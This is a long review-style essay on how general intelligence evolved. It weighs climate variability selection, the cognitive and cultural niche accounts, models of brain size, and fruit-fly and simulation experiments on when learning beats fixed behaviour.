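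For the animals, they compiled a database of more than 350 taxa (species or similar groups) of large plant-eaters from eastern Africa, including antelopes, pigs, giraffes, zebras, rhinos and elephants. Their main model used 187 of these from the past 3.75 million years, divided into blocks of 250,000 years. To allow for gaps in the fossil record, they used a method that wildlife biologists use to estimate populations from tagged animals. A species found in the first, second and fourth blocks must also have been alive in the third, and the model uses such gaps to estimate how incomplete the record is for each block. It can then estimate how many species really began and ended in each block, rather than how many first or last appear there as fossils.

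Cohen and colleagues compared the rates of speciation and extinction with five measures of variability: the eastern African records, sea temperatures around Africa, global ice volume, carbon dioxide and incoming sunlight. They tested each pairing with no lag and with lags of one and two blocks. The 30 correlations averaged −0.09, and none was statistically significant. A separate test using only animals and soils from the Turkana Basin in northern Kenya gave six correlations that averaged −0.02, and none of these was significant either.

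Cohen and colleagues are candid about the test's low power, which is easy to quantify. Each series has only 14 data points (12 for Turkana), and with 14 points a correlation has to exceed about 0.52 to count as significant. A true correlation of 0.3 would miss that mark more than four times in five. Still, if the true correlations were around 0.3, the 30 estimates should average well above zero, even if few of them were individually significant, and they don't. (The 30 are not independent, since ice volume and sea temperature move together, so this is weaker evidence than 30 separate failures would be.)

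The length of the blocks is a bigger problem. Each covers more than half of the 400,000-year cycle, so it mixes variable times with quiet ones and would blur an effect tied to Potts and Faith's eras. Cohen and colleagues could not use shorter blocks for the fossils, and they leave open whether faster cycles drove turnover. They also did not test for changes within species, where Potts's original mechanism operates. That mechanism and the 2015 extension may have opposite implications for extinction. If variability makes lineages more versatile, they should survive later upheavals better, so extinction rates could eventually fall.

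The result therefore counts against the claim that variability drove the origin and extinction of species over long periods, but it is much weaker evidence about versatile traits. It also casts some doubt on the hominin matches, since Potts and Faith used first appearances without correcting for gaps. Cohen and colleagues find no obvious rise in hominin speciation or extinction over the past 3.7 million years to match the rise in variability, though they warn that there are too few hominin fossils to settle the matter.

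### Did variability make brains larger?

*Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023) compiles the cranial capacities of 193 fossils. Until about two million years ago, hominin brains stayed at around 500 millilitres or less, only a little larger than those of living great apes. They then grew quickly in *Homo* but stayed about the same size in *Paranthropus* until at least 1.4 million years ago. Because the two groups overlapped in the same East African basins, they went through many of the same swings in climate. Climate variability was therefore not enough by itself to give a hominin lineage larger brains.

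Shultz and Maslin found that the first big increase in brain size, with *Homo erectus*, came when at least five of the seven Rift Valley basins held lakes. They put the increase at more than 80%, but that is relative to *Australopithecus afarensis*, which disappears from the record about a million years earlier. The increase is about 40% relative to *Homo habilis*, which was still alive at the time. Later, hominin brains in Africa grew more in dry periods with few lakes. Shultz and Maslin conclude that there may not be a simple link between climate pulses and brain size, and that social factors and competition within species may also have mattered.

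Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, tested brain size more directly. They matched 166 brain sizes from *Homo* fossils of the past million years with a climate model's estimates of conditions where and when each individual lived. They measured long-term variability as the spread in temperature, rainfall and plant growth over 10,000 years. Potts's hypothesis predicts larger brains where the spread is greater, but brains were somewhat larger where rainfall had been steadier. This effect explained little of the variation in brain size. One interpretation is that a large brain needs a dependable supply of food, so lineages with large brains died out where the supply kept failing.

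Will and colleagues tested whether their data could reveal an effect by creating 1,000 artificial datasets with a known effect built in. The tests usually missed the effect of long-term variability. The failure to find that variability favoured larger brains is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, and the small effect in the other direction is not very secure either. The method did detect a fairly large effect of temperature on body size, with people about 0.9% heavier for each degree of cooling. The fossils go back only a million years, so they can't test the earlier jump in *Homo erectus*.

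In 2024 Thomas Püschel and colleagues reported that most of the growth in hominin brains over the past seven million years happened gradually within species rather than in jumps when new species appeared. If they are right, the dates when species first appear are a poor guide to when minds changed, and the match between those dates and periods of variable climate has little to do with intelligence.

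### Do larger brains help living animals cope?

Living species allow a more direct test of a related idea, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved because flexible behaviour protects animals from environmental change. Some of the best support comes from birds released in new places. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 such introductions and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also more often invented new ways of feeding, which suggests that flexible behaviour helped them succeed.

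Evidence that large brains help animals in new places doesn't show that variable environments caused those brains to evolve. In 2017, Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero tried to separate the benefits of large brains from their origins in birds. They found that populations of larger-brained birds were more stable and suffered less when conditions varied, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. But when they reconstructed the order of events on the birds' family tree, larger brains had often evolved before the move into variable habitats. Variability therefore seems to have favored bird lineages that already had larger brains. If hominins followed the same course, a large brain would explain why *Homo* could live through variable eras, but something other than variability would have to explain why that brain evolved.

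The evidence from primates is less encouraging. In 2010 Janneke van Woerden and colleagues compared lemurs and lorises and found smaller brains in species that experienced stronger seasons. They attribute this to the brain's need for energy even in lean months. The same group later compared African and Asian monkeys and apes, with mixed results. Species with larger brains kept their energy intake steadier than their habitats would suggest, so their brains probably helped them, but species in strongly seasonal habitats did not have larger brains overall. All of this evidence concerns seasons and other changes within a lifetime, which Potts treated in 1998 as a rival explanation. No comparison of living species can show what happens to a lineage when its habitat changes every 10,000 years.

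### Coincidence, cause and cognition

Two bursts of innovation in southern Africa, about 77,000 to 73,000 and 65,000 to 59,000 years ago, produced finely worked points and some of the earliest symbolic objects. These bursts are well dated, but *Climate, Environment and Early Human Innovation* (2016) describes a dispute over whether unstable climates came just before them or were out of step with them. Most of hominin evolution can't be dated this precisely. Long trends also make it harder to infer causes, because climate variability, brain size and the range of occupied habitats have all increased over the past three million years, and any two rising quantities will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

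Even if new hominin species do cluster in variable eras, selection for versatility may not be the cause. Shultz and Maslin suggest that when the basins filled, the lakes separated populations, which then diverged, and that the high water also pushed growing populations out of the Rift Valley. The order of events within an era could in principle distinguish these explanations from variability selection, because a lake can divide a population the first time it fills, whereas variability selection needs many wet-dry cycles. But fossil dates can be too imprecise to show that order. The first appearance of *Paranthropus aethiopicus*, for example, is uncertain by 170,000 years, or about eight cycles.

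A link between variability and cognition is even harder to establish, because versatility takes many forms. The animals that replaced the giant grazers around Olorgesailie were versatile in their diets and in how long they could go without water, but researchers don't treat this as a sign of general intelligence. Early hominins that could both climb and walk upright were versatile in how they moved. Skulls preserve the volume of a brain but not how it worked, and a new kind of tool may reflect a better mind, an idea that spread from elsewhere or a river that had started to carry the right stones. To show that variability favoured general-purpose thinking in particular, researchers would have to find hominins in an unstable region changing their behaviour in ways that hominins in a stable region at the same time did not, and rule out contact and raw materials as the reason. Potts and colleagues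 propose checking whether the Middle Stone Age replaced the Acheulean under similar disturbance elsewhere in Africa, which would be one part of such a test. They also expect the new behaviour, once it had evolved, to spread into stable regions, which would gradually erase the contrast.

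## Did general intelligence come from a cognitive or cultural niche instead?

Hominins would have kept meeting new problems even in a climate that never changed, because most of their food came from organisms with defences. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats comes from an organism that is better off not being eaten. Prey evolve speed, armour and burrows, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences, all at the pace of natural selection. In 1987 Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore proposed that humans had escaped this evolutionary race by entering what they called the cognitive niche. A species in this niche gets its living by reasoning about causes and improvising tactics that prey, plants and rivals cannot evolve fast enough to counter.

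### Outpacing prey

Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, illustrates the idea with an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They light a piece of old termite nest, which gives off thick smoke, and fan the smoke into the burrow. Smoke rising elsewhere shows them the other exits, which they seal. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear the animal move. Once, the hunters dug several holes without finding the armadillo, so one of them knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it until the others could hear the knot. They dug there and found the armadillo. Some of this know-how came from earlier generations, and the hunters improvised some of it that day. Armadillos could perhaps evolve a defence over many generations,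 but the hunters can change their method in an afternoon.

Under variability selection, novelty comes from shifts in climate and landscape, whereas in the cognitive niche hominins create much of it themselves. Each new trap or weapon gives them access to foods and habitats that pose further problems. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* suggests that this kind of feedback made hominin evolution faster than outside changes alone would have. Pinker sees it as an advantage of the cognitive niche theory that it requires no particular change in climate. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *The Hominid Entry into the Cognitive Niche*, likewise reject the search for a single cause such as drought or the ice ages.

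This avoids the slow-change problem, since outwitting prey is useful in both wet and dry centuries. But if reasoning is useful everywhere, it is odd that only one lineage developed it to this degree. Pinker answers that a large brain has serious drawbacks, and that hominins had an unusual set of traits that made it more valuable. Walking upright had freed their grasping hands, they ate some meat (which takes more cunning to get than fruit), and they lived in groups where skills could spread. He cites comparative studies in which more intelligent species tend to eat more meat, live in larger groups and have longer childhoods. He admits that a precise answer may be impossible. The theory is weakest on timing, since advantages that lasted millions of years can't easily explain why brains grew quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

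Pinker thinks that know-how, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Telling somebody how to find armadillos takes a few seconds and the speaker keeps the knowledge, so knowledge is a good thing to trade if the listener is likely to return the favour. Long childhoods also fit this account. In data on hunter-gatherers that Pinker cites, men do not produce as many calories as they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. Skills that take this long to acquire are only worth learning in a species that lives long enough to use them.

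He proposes testing whether genes with particular effects on intelligence, language or sociality show signs of selection in the human lineage. One of his main examples is FOXP2, a gene whose mutation impairs speech and grammar. But in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a more diverse sample of human genomes and found no evidence of recent selection on FOXP2. Selection may still have acted on it much earlier. The test also can't distinguish the cognitive niche from its main rival, because people who think culture came first expect selection on language and social abilities too.

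### How could selection build improvisation?

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2001) try to explain what kind of mind the cognitive niche requires by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence solves a fixed set of problems that recurred throughout a species' past, as when a desert ant that has wandered in search of food computes a straight line home. Improvisational intelligence solves new problems by using facts that hold only at a particular place and time. Their example is a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who tips arrows with a poison found in one local species of beetle, and only in its larvae. Most humans have never lived near this beetle, so selection can't have built a mechanism for making beetle-poisoned arrows.

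Cosmides and Tooby see two obstacles to the evolution of improvisation. One is the number of possibilities. If a plan has ten steps and ten options at each, there are ten billion plans to consider. If the planner already knows enough to narrow each step to two options, there are 1,024. They argue that a mechanism with no built-in knowledge has too many possibilities to search, so evolution seems able to produce only "general ineptitude or narrow competences".

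The other obstacle, which Potts also faced, is that selection can't prepare a species for conditions that haven't arrived. Human colour vision corrects for the changing colour of daylight, because daylight has always changed, but it fails under sodium street lamps, which are new.

Their tentative solution is that the mind contains many specialised parts, for things such as objects, animals, tools and other people's beliefs, and that these parts can work on the same situation. A toolmaker can see a bone both as part of an animal and as a material to shape like stone. A new situation may still have familiar elements, and each additional specialised part increases the number of ways to interpret it. Such a mind can also use general rules of inference, because the specialised parts keep the search small. It must then keep track of where each fact holds, because the belief that the mushrooms here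 are edible could kill someone who acts on it three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby call the machinery for this "scope syntax".

If they are right, the combination is general even though none of its parts is. They predict that improvisation should stall when the elements are new, and they think it does, but they offer no experiment to show it. They also say that probably nobody has a full account of how improvisation evolved. Their argument about search seems sound against a mechanism with no knowledge, but a general learner could acquire the knowledge that narrows its search during its own lifetime. So the disagreement is really about how much of this knowledge has to be in the genes.

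### Is there a general ability?

In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik start from the same puzzle. Evolution can easily add specialised modules one at a time, so the ancestral vertebrate condition may be a small set of modules with no general ability. Yet people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a single general factor. The review finds that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with a similar factor in those animals, but that the results need validating, especially in primates. If the finding holds, general ability is much older than hominins, and hominin ecology is needed only to explain why it grew.

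A general factor doesn't prove that there is a general mechanism, however. In a commentary published with the review, the cognitive scientist Franck Ramus argued that general intelligence could emerge from many abilities that selection favoured separately. Suppose, for example, that each test score depends equally on ten specialised parts of the mind, which vary independently between individuals. If every pair of tests has three parts in common, every pair of scores will have a correlation of 0.3. A statistician would then find a general factor even though the mind had only specialised parts.

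The evidence for specialised mechanisms is ambiguous too. Adults have dedicated brain mechanisms for reading, but people have been writing for only 5,000 to 6,000 years, too short a time for genetic evolution to have produced them. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses this example to argue that culture builds some specialised mechanisms within each lifetime, while most behaviour runs on mechanisms that humans share with other animals. Burkart and colleagues similarly allow for modules that an animal acquires through learning and practice. So finding a specialised mechanism in an adult doesn't show that selection produced it, and counting modules can't settle the dispute.

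### Know-how that no individual could work out

Both sides of that dispute focus mostly on the individual mind. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, think this is the wrong place to look for the reason humans can live almost anywhere. They describe how the Inuit of the central Arctic survived winters that average −25 to −35 °C. Women used needles that made holes narrower than the thread to sew parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. Hunters found seals' breathing holes under the snow, probed the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, and laid a bit of down over the opening that would move when a seal arrived. Because they had no good wood for bows, they used short ones with a web of sinew lashed along the back to stop them breaking. Boyd and colleagues doubt that any individual, however clever, could invent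 all this in time to survive.

They offer two kinds of natural experiment as evidence. In the first, explorers get stranded where local people are thriving. John Franklin's British expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846, with a large library and three years of food. Everyone died, though the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and brought his crew through safely. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed in a place that supported only small groups, and scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had weakened them.

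The second kind is better evidence, because it concerns people who already lived in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors lost the kayak, the bow and arrow and the leister, a three-pronged fishing spear. They remembered what these tools looked like and had strong reason to make them again, but could not work out how. For about 40 years they were unable to hunt caribou, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew.

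Boyd and colleagues explain how such technology can arise without anybody understanding it. Suppose someone sees that an uncle's bow shoots further than their own, and copies its thickness, its taper and the way its sinew is plaited. Only the plaiting matters, but the new bow is still better than their old one. If another person combines that plaiting with a better shape copied from somebody else, the result may be better than any bow of the previous generation, although nobody invented anything. The copier only has to judge who is successful. Cultural learning can even overrule a person's own reactions. Chilli peppers cause pain, yet people in the Americas learned to enjoy them in meat dishes, where they probably protected against food poisoning. In Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain fish that can carry toxins, but they give quite different reasons for doing so.

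On the cultural niche account, a human population can be far more versatile than any of its members, so no single mind has to be general enough to solve the problems of living in the Arctic. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, point out that the same brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari, the Inuit on the sea ice and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay. These groups differ in the accumulated know-how they learn from.

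### How the cognitive side can reply

Defenders of the cognitive niche never claimed that one person could reinvent Arctic technology. Barrett and colleagues had already written that learning from others makes improvisation practical, since it spreads the effort of each discovery over many people and generations. Two years after the critique, Pinker (2013) restated his position in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, which gave language a central role as a way to pass on discoveries about cause and effect. From this point of view, Franklin's men lacked knowledge that earlier Inuit had worked out by reasoning, so their deaths are weak evidence of how people first acquired it.

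Boyd and colleagues object to the argument that copying helps by saving effort. Evolutionary models show that if copying only makes information easier to get, copiers multiply until the advantage disappears, and the population ends up no better adapted than before. For the population to benefit, copying must also help people produce better information, for instance by letting them reason for themselves only when the evidence is clear. The earlier argument leaves out this requirement, but selective copying meets it and is compatible with the cognitive niche.

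A more useful question is whether people understand the techniques they use. If people developed techniques by reasoning and taught that reasoning to others, users should often know why each feature is there. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, tested a version of this with a wheel that rolled down a track. Participants had five attempts each to make it faster by sliding weights along its spokes. They worked in chains of five, with each person seeing the previous person's last settings and results. The wheels got faster along the chains, but participants' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve. So technology can improve without causal understanding, at least over a few steps on a simple device. The experiment didn't test whether people could invent such a device without that understanding.

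Boyd and colleagues' own example of innovation involves both causal reasoning and cultural transmission. When firearms reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters could not aim from a kayak before it veered off course. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the boat, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. It didn't work well. Younger hunters copied it anyway, and hid their crude plates below the waterline out of embarrassment. The underwater position turned out to be what the design needed, and small improvements over the next 50 years produced the modern kayak keel. Reimer was clearly reasoning about causes, but the crucial step was an accident that other people noticed and kept.

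The two accounts partly agree. Boyd and colleagues accept that flexible cognition matters, but they note that primates differ in it by degree, whereas humans far exceed every other primate in their range of habitats and capacity for cumulative learning. Experiments with puzzle boxes show how human learning differs. Children copy every step an adult takes, including obviously useless ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless steps and open the box more efficiently. Copying everything lets children learn steps that matter for reasons nobody can see, even though the chimpanzees seem to reason better on this task.

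### Which pressures can produce a human-sized brain?

Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, tested ecological, social and life-history explanations for brain size across living primates and carnivores. In primates, diet was the factor most consistently associated with brain size, though there was some support for social life too. In carnivores, the best predictor was home range size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that correlations like these don't show whether brain size or way of life changed first.

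One approach is to build models that predict brain sizes in kilograms and see which pressures give the right answer. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published the best-known result in 2018. Their model follows females who divide their energy between growing a brain, the rest of the body and reproductive tissue. The energy requirements come from measurements. Maintaining a kilogram of brain tissue takes 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as ordinary body tissue, so a 1.3-kilogram brain uses around 13 watts. The brain holds skills, which bring in energy through four kinds of challenge: working against the environment alone, working against it with a partner, competing with another individual, and competing as a pair against another pair.

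The researchers varied the mix of challenges and measured the brain size that evolved. A mix of about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups came closest to modern humans, with almost no competition between individuals. Social competition started arms races in brain size, but the brains came to need too much energy to be sustained at a human scale. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. These results go against the popular idea that humans became clever mainly by outwitting each other. They fit a more recent argument in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) that group life removes some sources of uncertainty as well as creating others, so it need not demand more thinking.

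Hard ecology was not enough in the model, however. Human-sized brains evolved only if people who already had a lot of skill could still gain much more by learning. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, suggests that cumulative culture would make this possible, since a skilled adult can go on learning when the population knows more than any one member does. But the model doesn't contain any culture, so he calls it "seemingly cumulative culture", and anything else that kept learning worthwhile would have the same effect.

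In the 2024 version, González-Forero modelled the evolution of brains from australopithecine to modern size and found no direct selection for larger brains. Selection acted on the number of mature egg follicles, and brains grew as a by-product because the genes that produced large, skilled brains also produced more follicles later in life. This surprising result follows partly from how he set up the model. Everyone has the same chance of survival at every age, and fertility depends only on follicles, so brain size cannot affect fitness directly. If the model had let clever people avoid predators or famine, selection would have acted directly on their brains as well.

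The bigger limitation for the question of generality is that the model treats skill as one quantity, so a flexible reasoner, someone with a large stock of memorised techniques and a good imitator can all look the same in it. The researchers also chose the mix of challenges to match each species' brain and body sizes, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say the next step is to compare rival models formally against the data.

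Other models include culture from the start. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, model brains as stores for information that individuals acquire alone or from others, and look for the conditions under which brains and culture drive each other's growth. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also produce this runaway process in simulations, and find it more likely when some of the behaviours that spread help the individual and others help the group. The process can only happen if members of the species occasionally invent useful behaviours that are hard to learn. These models still depend on invention, because individuals need useful behaviours to copy.

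### Reasoning, copying or both

In the cognitive niche account, selection acted on the ability to work out causes, along with the language and cooperation that made discoveries worth sharing. In the cultural niche account, it acted mainly on learning from others, including choosing whom to copy and trusting methods the learner doesn't understand. Boyd and colleagues expect this to favour larger brains too, because there is more to learn, store and organise. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022) goes further and treats advanced human cognition as a result of selection for passing on culture. Both accounts therefore predict bigger brains and better tools, so it is hard to tell them apart using fossils or stone flakes.

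Evidence from capuchin monkeys suggests that reasoning and copying are at least partly separate abilities. Capuchins are among the cleverest animals and live in groups, but according to Boyd and Richerson, good laboratory studies indicate that they don't learn new behaviour by watching each other. Intelligence and sociability therefore don't automatically produce copying. Copying also has trouble getting started, because there is no complex know-how to copy until many individuals can already copy it, so something else had to produce the first techniques. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) begins with an ape ancestor that was already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on learned tool use. The most plausible order is probably that some reasoning came first and produced techniques worth copying, and that selection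 for copying and for reasoning then reinforced each other.

Copying is a fairly general mechanism. The same ability can transmit a bow design, a fishing method or a food taboo, and it served people well in the Arctic although it evolved in Africa. But it only works on problems that somebody nearby has already solved. When the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks, the survivors could still copy, but they had no one to copy kayak-making from until people arrived from Baffin Island.

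## When does a changing environment favour learning over fixed behaviour?

A population that lives by copying still needs somebody to discover things. Discovery takes time and energy and leads to mistakes, whereas a behaviour fixed in the genes works from birth. Biologists have used mathematics, simulated animals and real fruit flies to study which environments favour learning despite these drawbacks. They mostly use "learning" to mean any change in behaviour that comes from experience, such as a fly avoiding a fruit that once tasted bitter. This is much simpler than learning to smoke an armadillo out of its burrow, so their results show when variability favours flexibility, and only indirectly whether it favours general intelligence.

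Most of these biologists agree that change matters. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) find that the meaning of "change" varies markedly between models, and that few experiments test the models directly.

### Persistence within a lifetime and between generations

According to Bergman and Feldman's *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), the behavioural ecologist David Stephens concluded that learning is favoured when events change between generations but are regular within one. The traditional view was that learning is an adaptation to change, but if the world changes too fast, whatever an animal learns is out of date before it can use it. To account for this, Stephens split predictability into two terms in 1991. Within-lifetime persistence is how well today predicts tomorrow for one individual, and between-generation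 persistence is how well the parents' conditions predict the offspring's.

A small example shows why. Suppose an animal lives for ten seasons and in each season chooses between two kinds of root, one worth a point and the other worthless. A fixed eater inherits a taste for whichever root was good when its parent was born, which is about as closely as genes could ever follow the environment. A learner samples both roots in its first season, for half a point, and from then on eats whichever root was good the season before. Its larger brain costs it another half point over its life. The average lifetime scores are:

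| | Offspring are born into their parents' conditions | The good root at birth is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| **The good root stays the same for life** | Fixed 10, learner 9 | Fixed 5, learner 9 |
| **The good root is a new coin toss every season** | Fixed 5.5, learner 4.5 | Fixed 5, learner 4.5 |

The learner outscores the fixed eater only when the good roots change between generations but stay the same within a lifetime. If $w$ is the chance that a good root is still good next season, the learner scores $9w$, whatever happened to its parents. Change between generations only lowers the fixed eater's score. It can't help a learner if today's good roots don't predict tomorrow's, which is why Stephens gave more weight to persistence within a lifetime.

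When the good root does stay the same for life, the fixed eater scores higher on average as long as more than nine generations in ten resemble the one before. The climate shifts in Potts's hypothesis happen much less often than once in ten generations. With a change every 420 generations, or half of the main East African rainfall cycle, the fixed eater averages 9.98 points and the learner 9. This is the slow-change problem again. Every fixed eater has the wrong root in the generation after a change, but learners that had been doing 10% worse would have died out long before then.

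### Breeding flies in a changing world

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, write that despite all the research on learning, "we have few hard facts about how learning evolves". Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki published the best-known experiment on the question in 2002, and Mery (2003) gives its full design in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*.

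Every generation, 150 fruit flies from each of eight populations spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes to lay eggs on, one of orange jelly and one of pineapple. For the first three hours, one dish also contained quinine, which is so bitter that the flies laid under 2% of their eggs there. The researchers then replaced both dishes with ones without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so a gene for preferring orange would spread in one generation and become rarer in the next, whereas a fly that remembered which fruit to avoid would do well in both.

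From about generation 15, flies in these populations were consistently better at avoiding the fruit that had been bitter. Near the end of the 51-generation experiment, Mery compared the selected flies with controls in more detail. The selected flies changed their preference after a single 45-minute training session, while the controls needed 135 minutes of training to avoid pineapple and 225 to avoid orange. The selected flies still remembered three hours after training, but the controls had forgotten within two. With 315 minutes of training, however, the controls did just as well.

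Mery bred the control flies from eggs laid on orange in one generation and on pineapple in the next, as with the selected flies, but never gave them quinine. The controls therefore had nothing to learn from, and they didn't evolve better learning. Changing the fruit between generations favoured learning only when what flies learned in the first hours of the test still held in the last ones.

Better learning also had drawbacks. Larvae from the selected populations competed less well for food, a disadvantage that Mery thinks they had whether or not they ever learned anything as adults. Flies that had to learn something every day laid fewer eggs.

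Selection on two fruits also improved the flies' learning about others. At generation 43, Mery tested the flies on apple and tomato, which their ancestors had not met during the experiment. The selected flies still avoided the fruit that had been bitter, while the controls showed no response. The task was otherwise the same, and Mery leaves open whether the selected flies would do better on different kinds of task.

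In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a later thesis that Stephens supervised, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) bred flies for 40 generations while separately varying how reliable smells and colours were as cues. Where smell was reliable, flies evolved to learn better about smells than colours, and where colour was reliable the reverse happened. This fits Pigliucci's view that flexible traits are adaptations to particular patterns of variation, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that variability improves learning in general.

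Another experiment in the thesis comes closest to a direct test of Stephens's idea. For 30 generations Dunlap-Lehtilä varied how fixed the best action was and how reliable a fly's experience was, and found that the combination determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. If orange is the better choice in 80% of generations, a fly born preferring orange is right 80% of the time. A fly that follows its experience is right as often as its experience is, so evolution favours learning only if experience is more than 80% reliable (and a little more than that, to make up for the drawbacks of learning).

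In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) kept flies for 11 generations at a constant 27 °C, in a daily cycle between 21 and 33 °C, or at the cycle's eight temperatures in an order reshuffled every week, which gave the flies little basis for predicting the temperature. The researchers then reared all the flies identically for two generations to remove the effects of the parents' conditions. Flies from the regular cycle had evolved longer lives, and those from the shuffled regime laid fewer eggs. But the populations did not differ in how strongly their survival and egg-laying responded to temperature, so neither kind of variation had made them more flexible.

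This experiment was short, had only three populations per regime, and did not measure learning. Still, it counts against the simple expectation that random variation will produce flexibility, since random change seems only to have burdened these flies.

### Learning where nothing changes

Stephens's reasoning suggests that learning is a waste in a constant environment, at least if animals already make the right choice by instinct. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested this by selecting some fly populations for laying eggs on orange and others for laying on pineapple. Half of the selection regimes also gave the flies a chance to learn which fruit to avoid. In those regimes the flies evolved better learning, although the right fruit was the same in every generation.

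A likely reason is that the inherited preference had not yet fully adapted. While flies are still born with the wrong preference, those that can learn the right one have an advantage. Learning also affected how fast the genes changed. The chance to learn sped up genetic change in the populations selected for pineapple, which evolved a stronger inborn preference for it. It slowed the change in those selected for orange, whose inborn preference shifted less. The experiment can't show whether the flies would have kept their better learning once the inborn preference was good enough.

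Learning could also be favoured indefinitely because there may be too much to inherit. Dridi and Lehmann (2016), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, model an animal whose world is the same in every generation but contains many distinct challenges, such as different foods and predators. The animal has $m$ memory slots. Each can hold an inborn response, which is always right, or be left free for responses that the animal learns, forgets and replaces. The animal meets challenges in blocks of $N_b$, as it would if it spent a while in one feeding patch before moving on.

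Start with animals that use every slot for inborn responses. A mutant that frees one slot for learning does better if

$$P_L\,(N_s - m + 1)\,(\pi_L - \pi_U) > \pi_C - \pi_U$$

where $N_s$ is the number of challenges in the world and $P_L$ is the chance that the animal meets the same challenge twice running. The payoffs are $\pi_C$ for a correct response, $\pi_L$ for a learned one and $\pi_U$ for a guess. The right-hand side is what the animal loses by giving up one perfect inborn response, and the left-hand side is what it gains on everything its genes don't cover.

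One of their settings has 20 slots and payoffs of 10 for a correct response, 5.5 for a learned one and 1 for a guess. If challenges come in blocks of ten and the animal moves on to a new block half the time, then in a world of 40 challenges the left side is about 5.9 and the right side 9, so learning can't get started. With 400 challenges, the left side rises to about 88 and learning spreads easily. But if the animal faces all 400 at once instead of ten at a time, the left side falls to 4.3, because a challenge rarely recurs while the animal still remembers it.

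Stephens's within-lifetime condition still holds, but change between generations isn't necessary for learning to be favoured when the world contains more than the genes can store. The same limit on storage works against a pupil who memorises sums. The learner in this model has a small, reusable list instead of a fixed one, and it still has to guess the first time it meets anything new, so it isn't a general problem-solver.

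### How much change does learning need?

The theory predicts a range of conditions in which learning is advantageous, and one might expect more change within that range to produce better learners. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, tested this in a simulated population of 1,000 animals. Each animal had a neural network of ten nodes that estimated how nourishing a food was from a single cue, such as its colour. Foods with cues near a certain value were the most nourishing, and that value changed from time to time.

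Each animal lived for 500 time steps. During an initial learning period, it sampled random foods, compared its predictions with their true values, and adjusted four of its network's connections to reduce the error. For the rest of its life, it repeatedly chose between five foods. Animals that gathered more energy had more offspring, which inherited the network their parent was born with, the length of its learning period and its learning rate, but nothing the parent had learned. The only disadvantage of learning was that it took time away from feeding.

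An animal that chose at random would get about 41% of the energy in the best food on offer. When the peak moved a long way every generation, animals that couldn't learn did no better than that. When it moved a little every 100 generations, mutation and selection kept the non-learners' inborn networks up to date, so they chose as well as learners, and they had more time to eat. In that case learning tended to disappear from the population.

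Where learning did survive, the animals evolved similar numbers of lessons (a median of around 17 when the peak moved every generation), similar learning rates and similar success, however often or far the peak moved. Kozielska and Weissing believe they are the first to report this, since earlier models had found that learning became tuned to the rate of change. Their explanation is that once the animals could learn well, their genes stopped changing to follow the peak. The inborn network stayed much the same and each animal found the peak for itself, which didn't depend on where the peak had been before.

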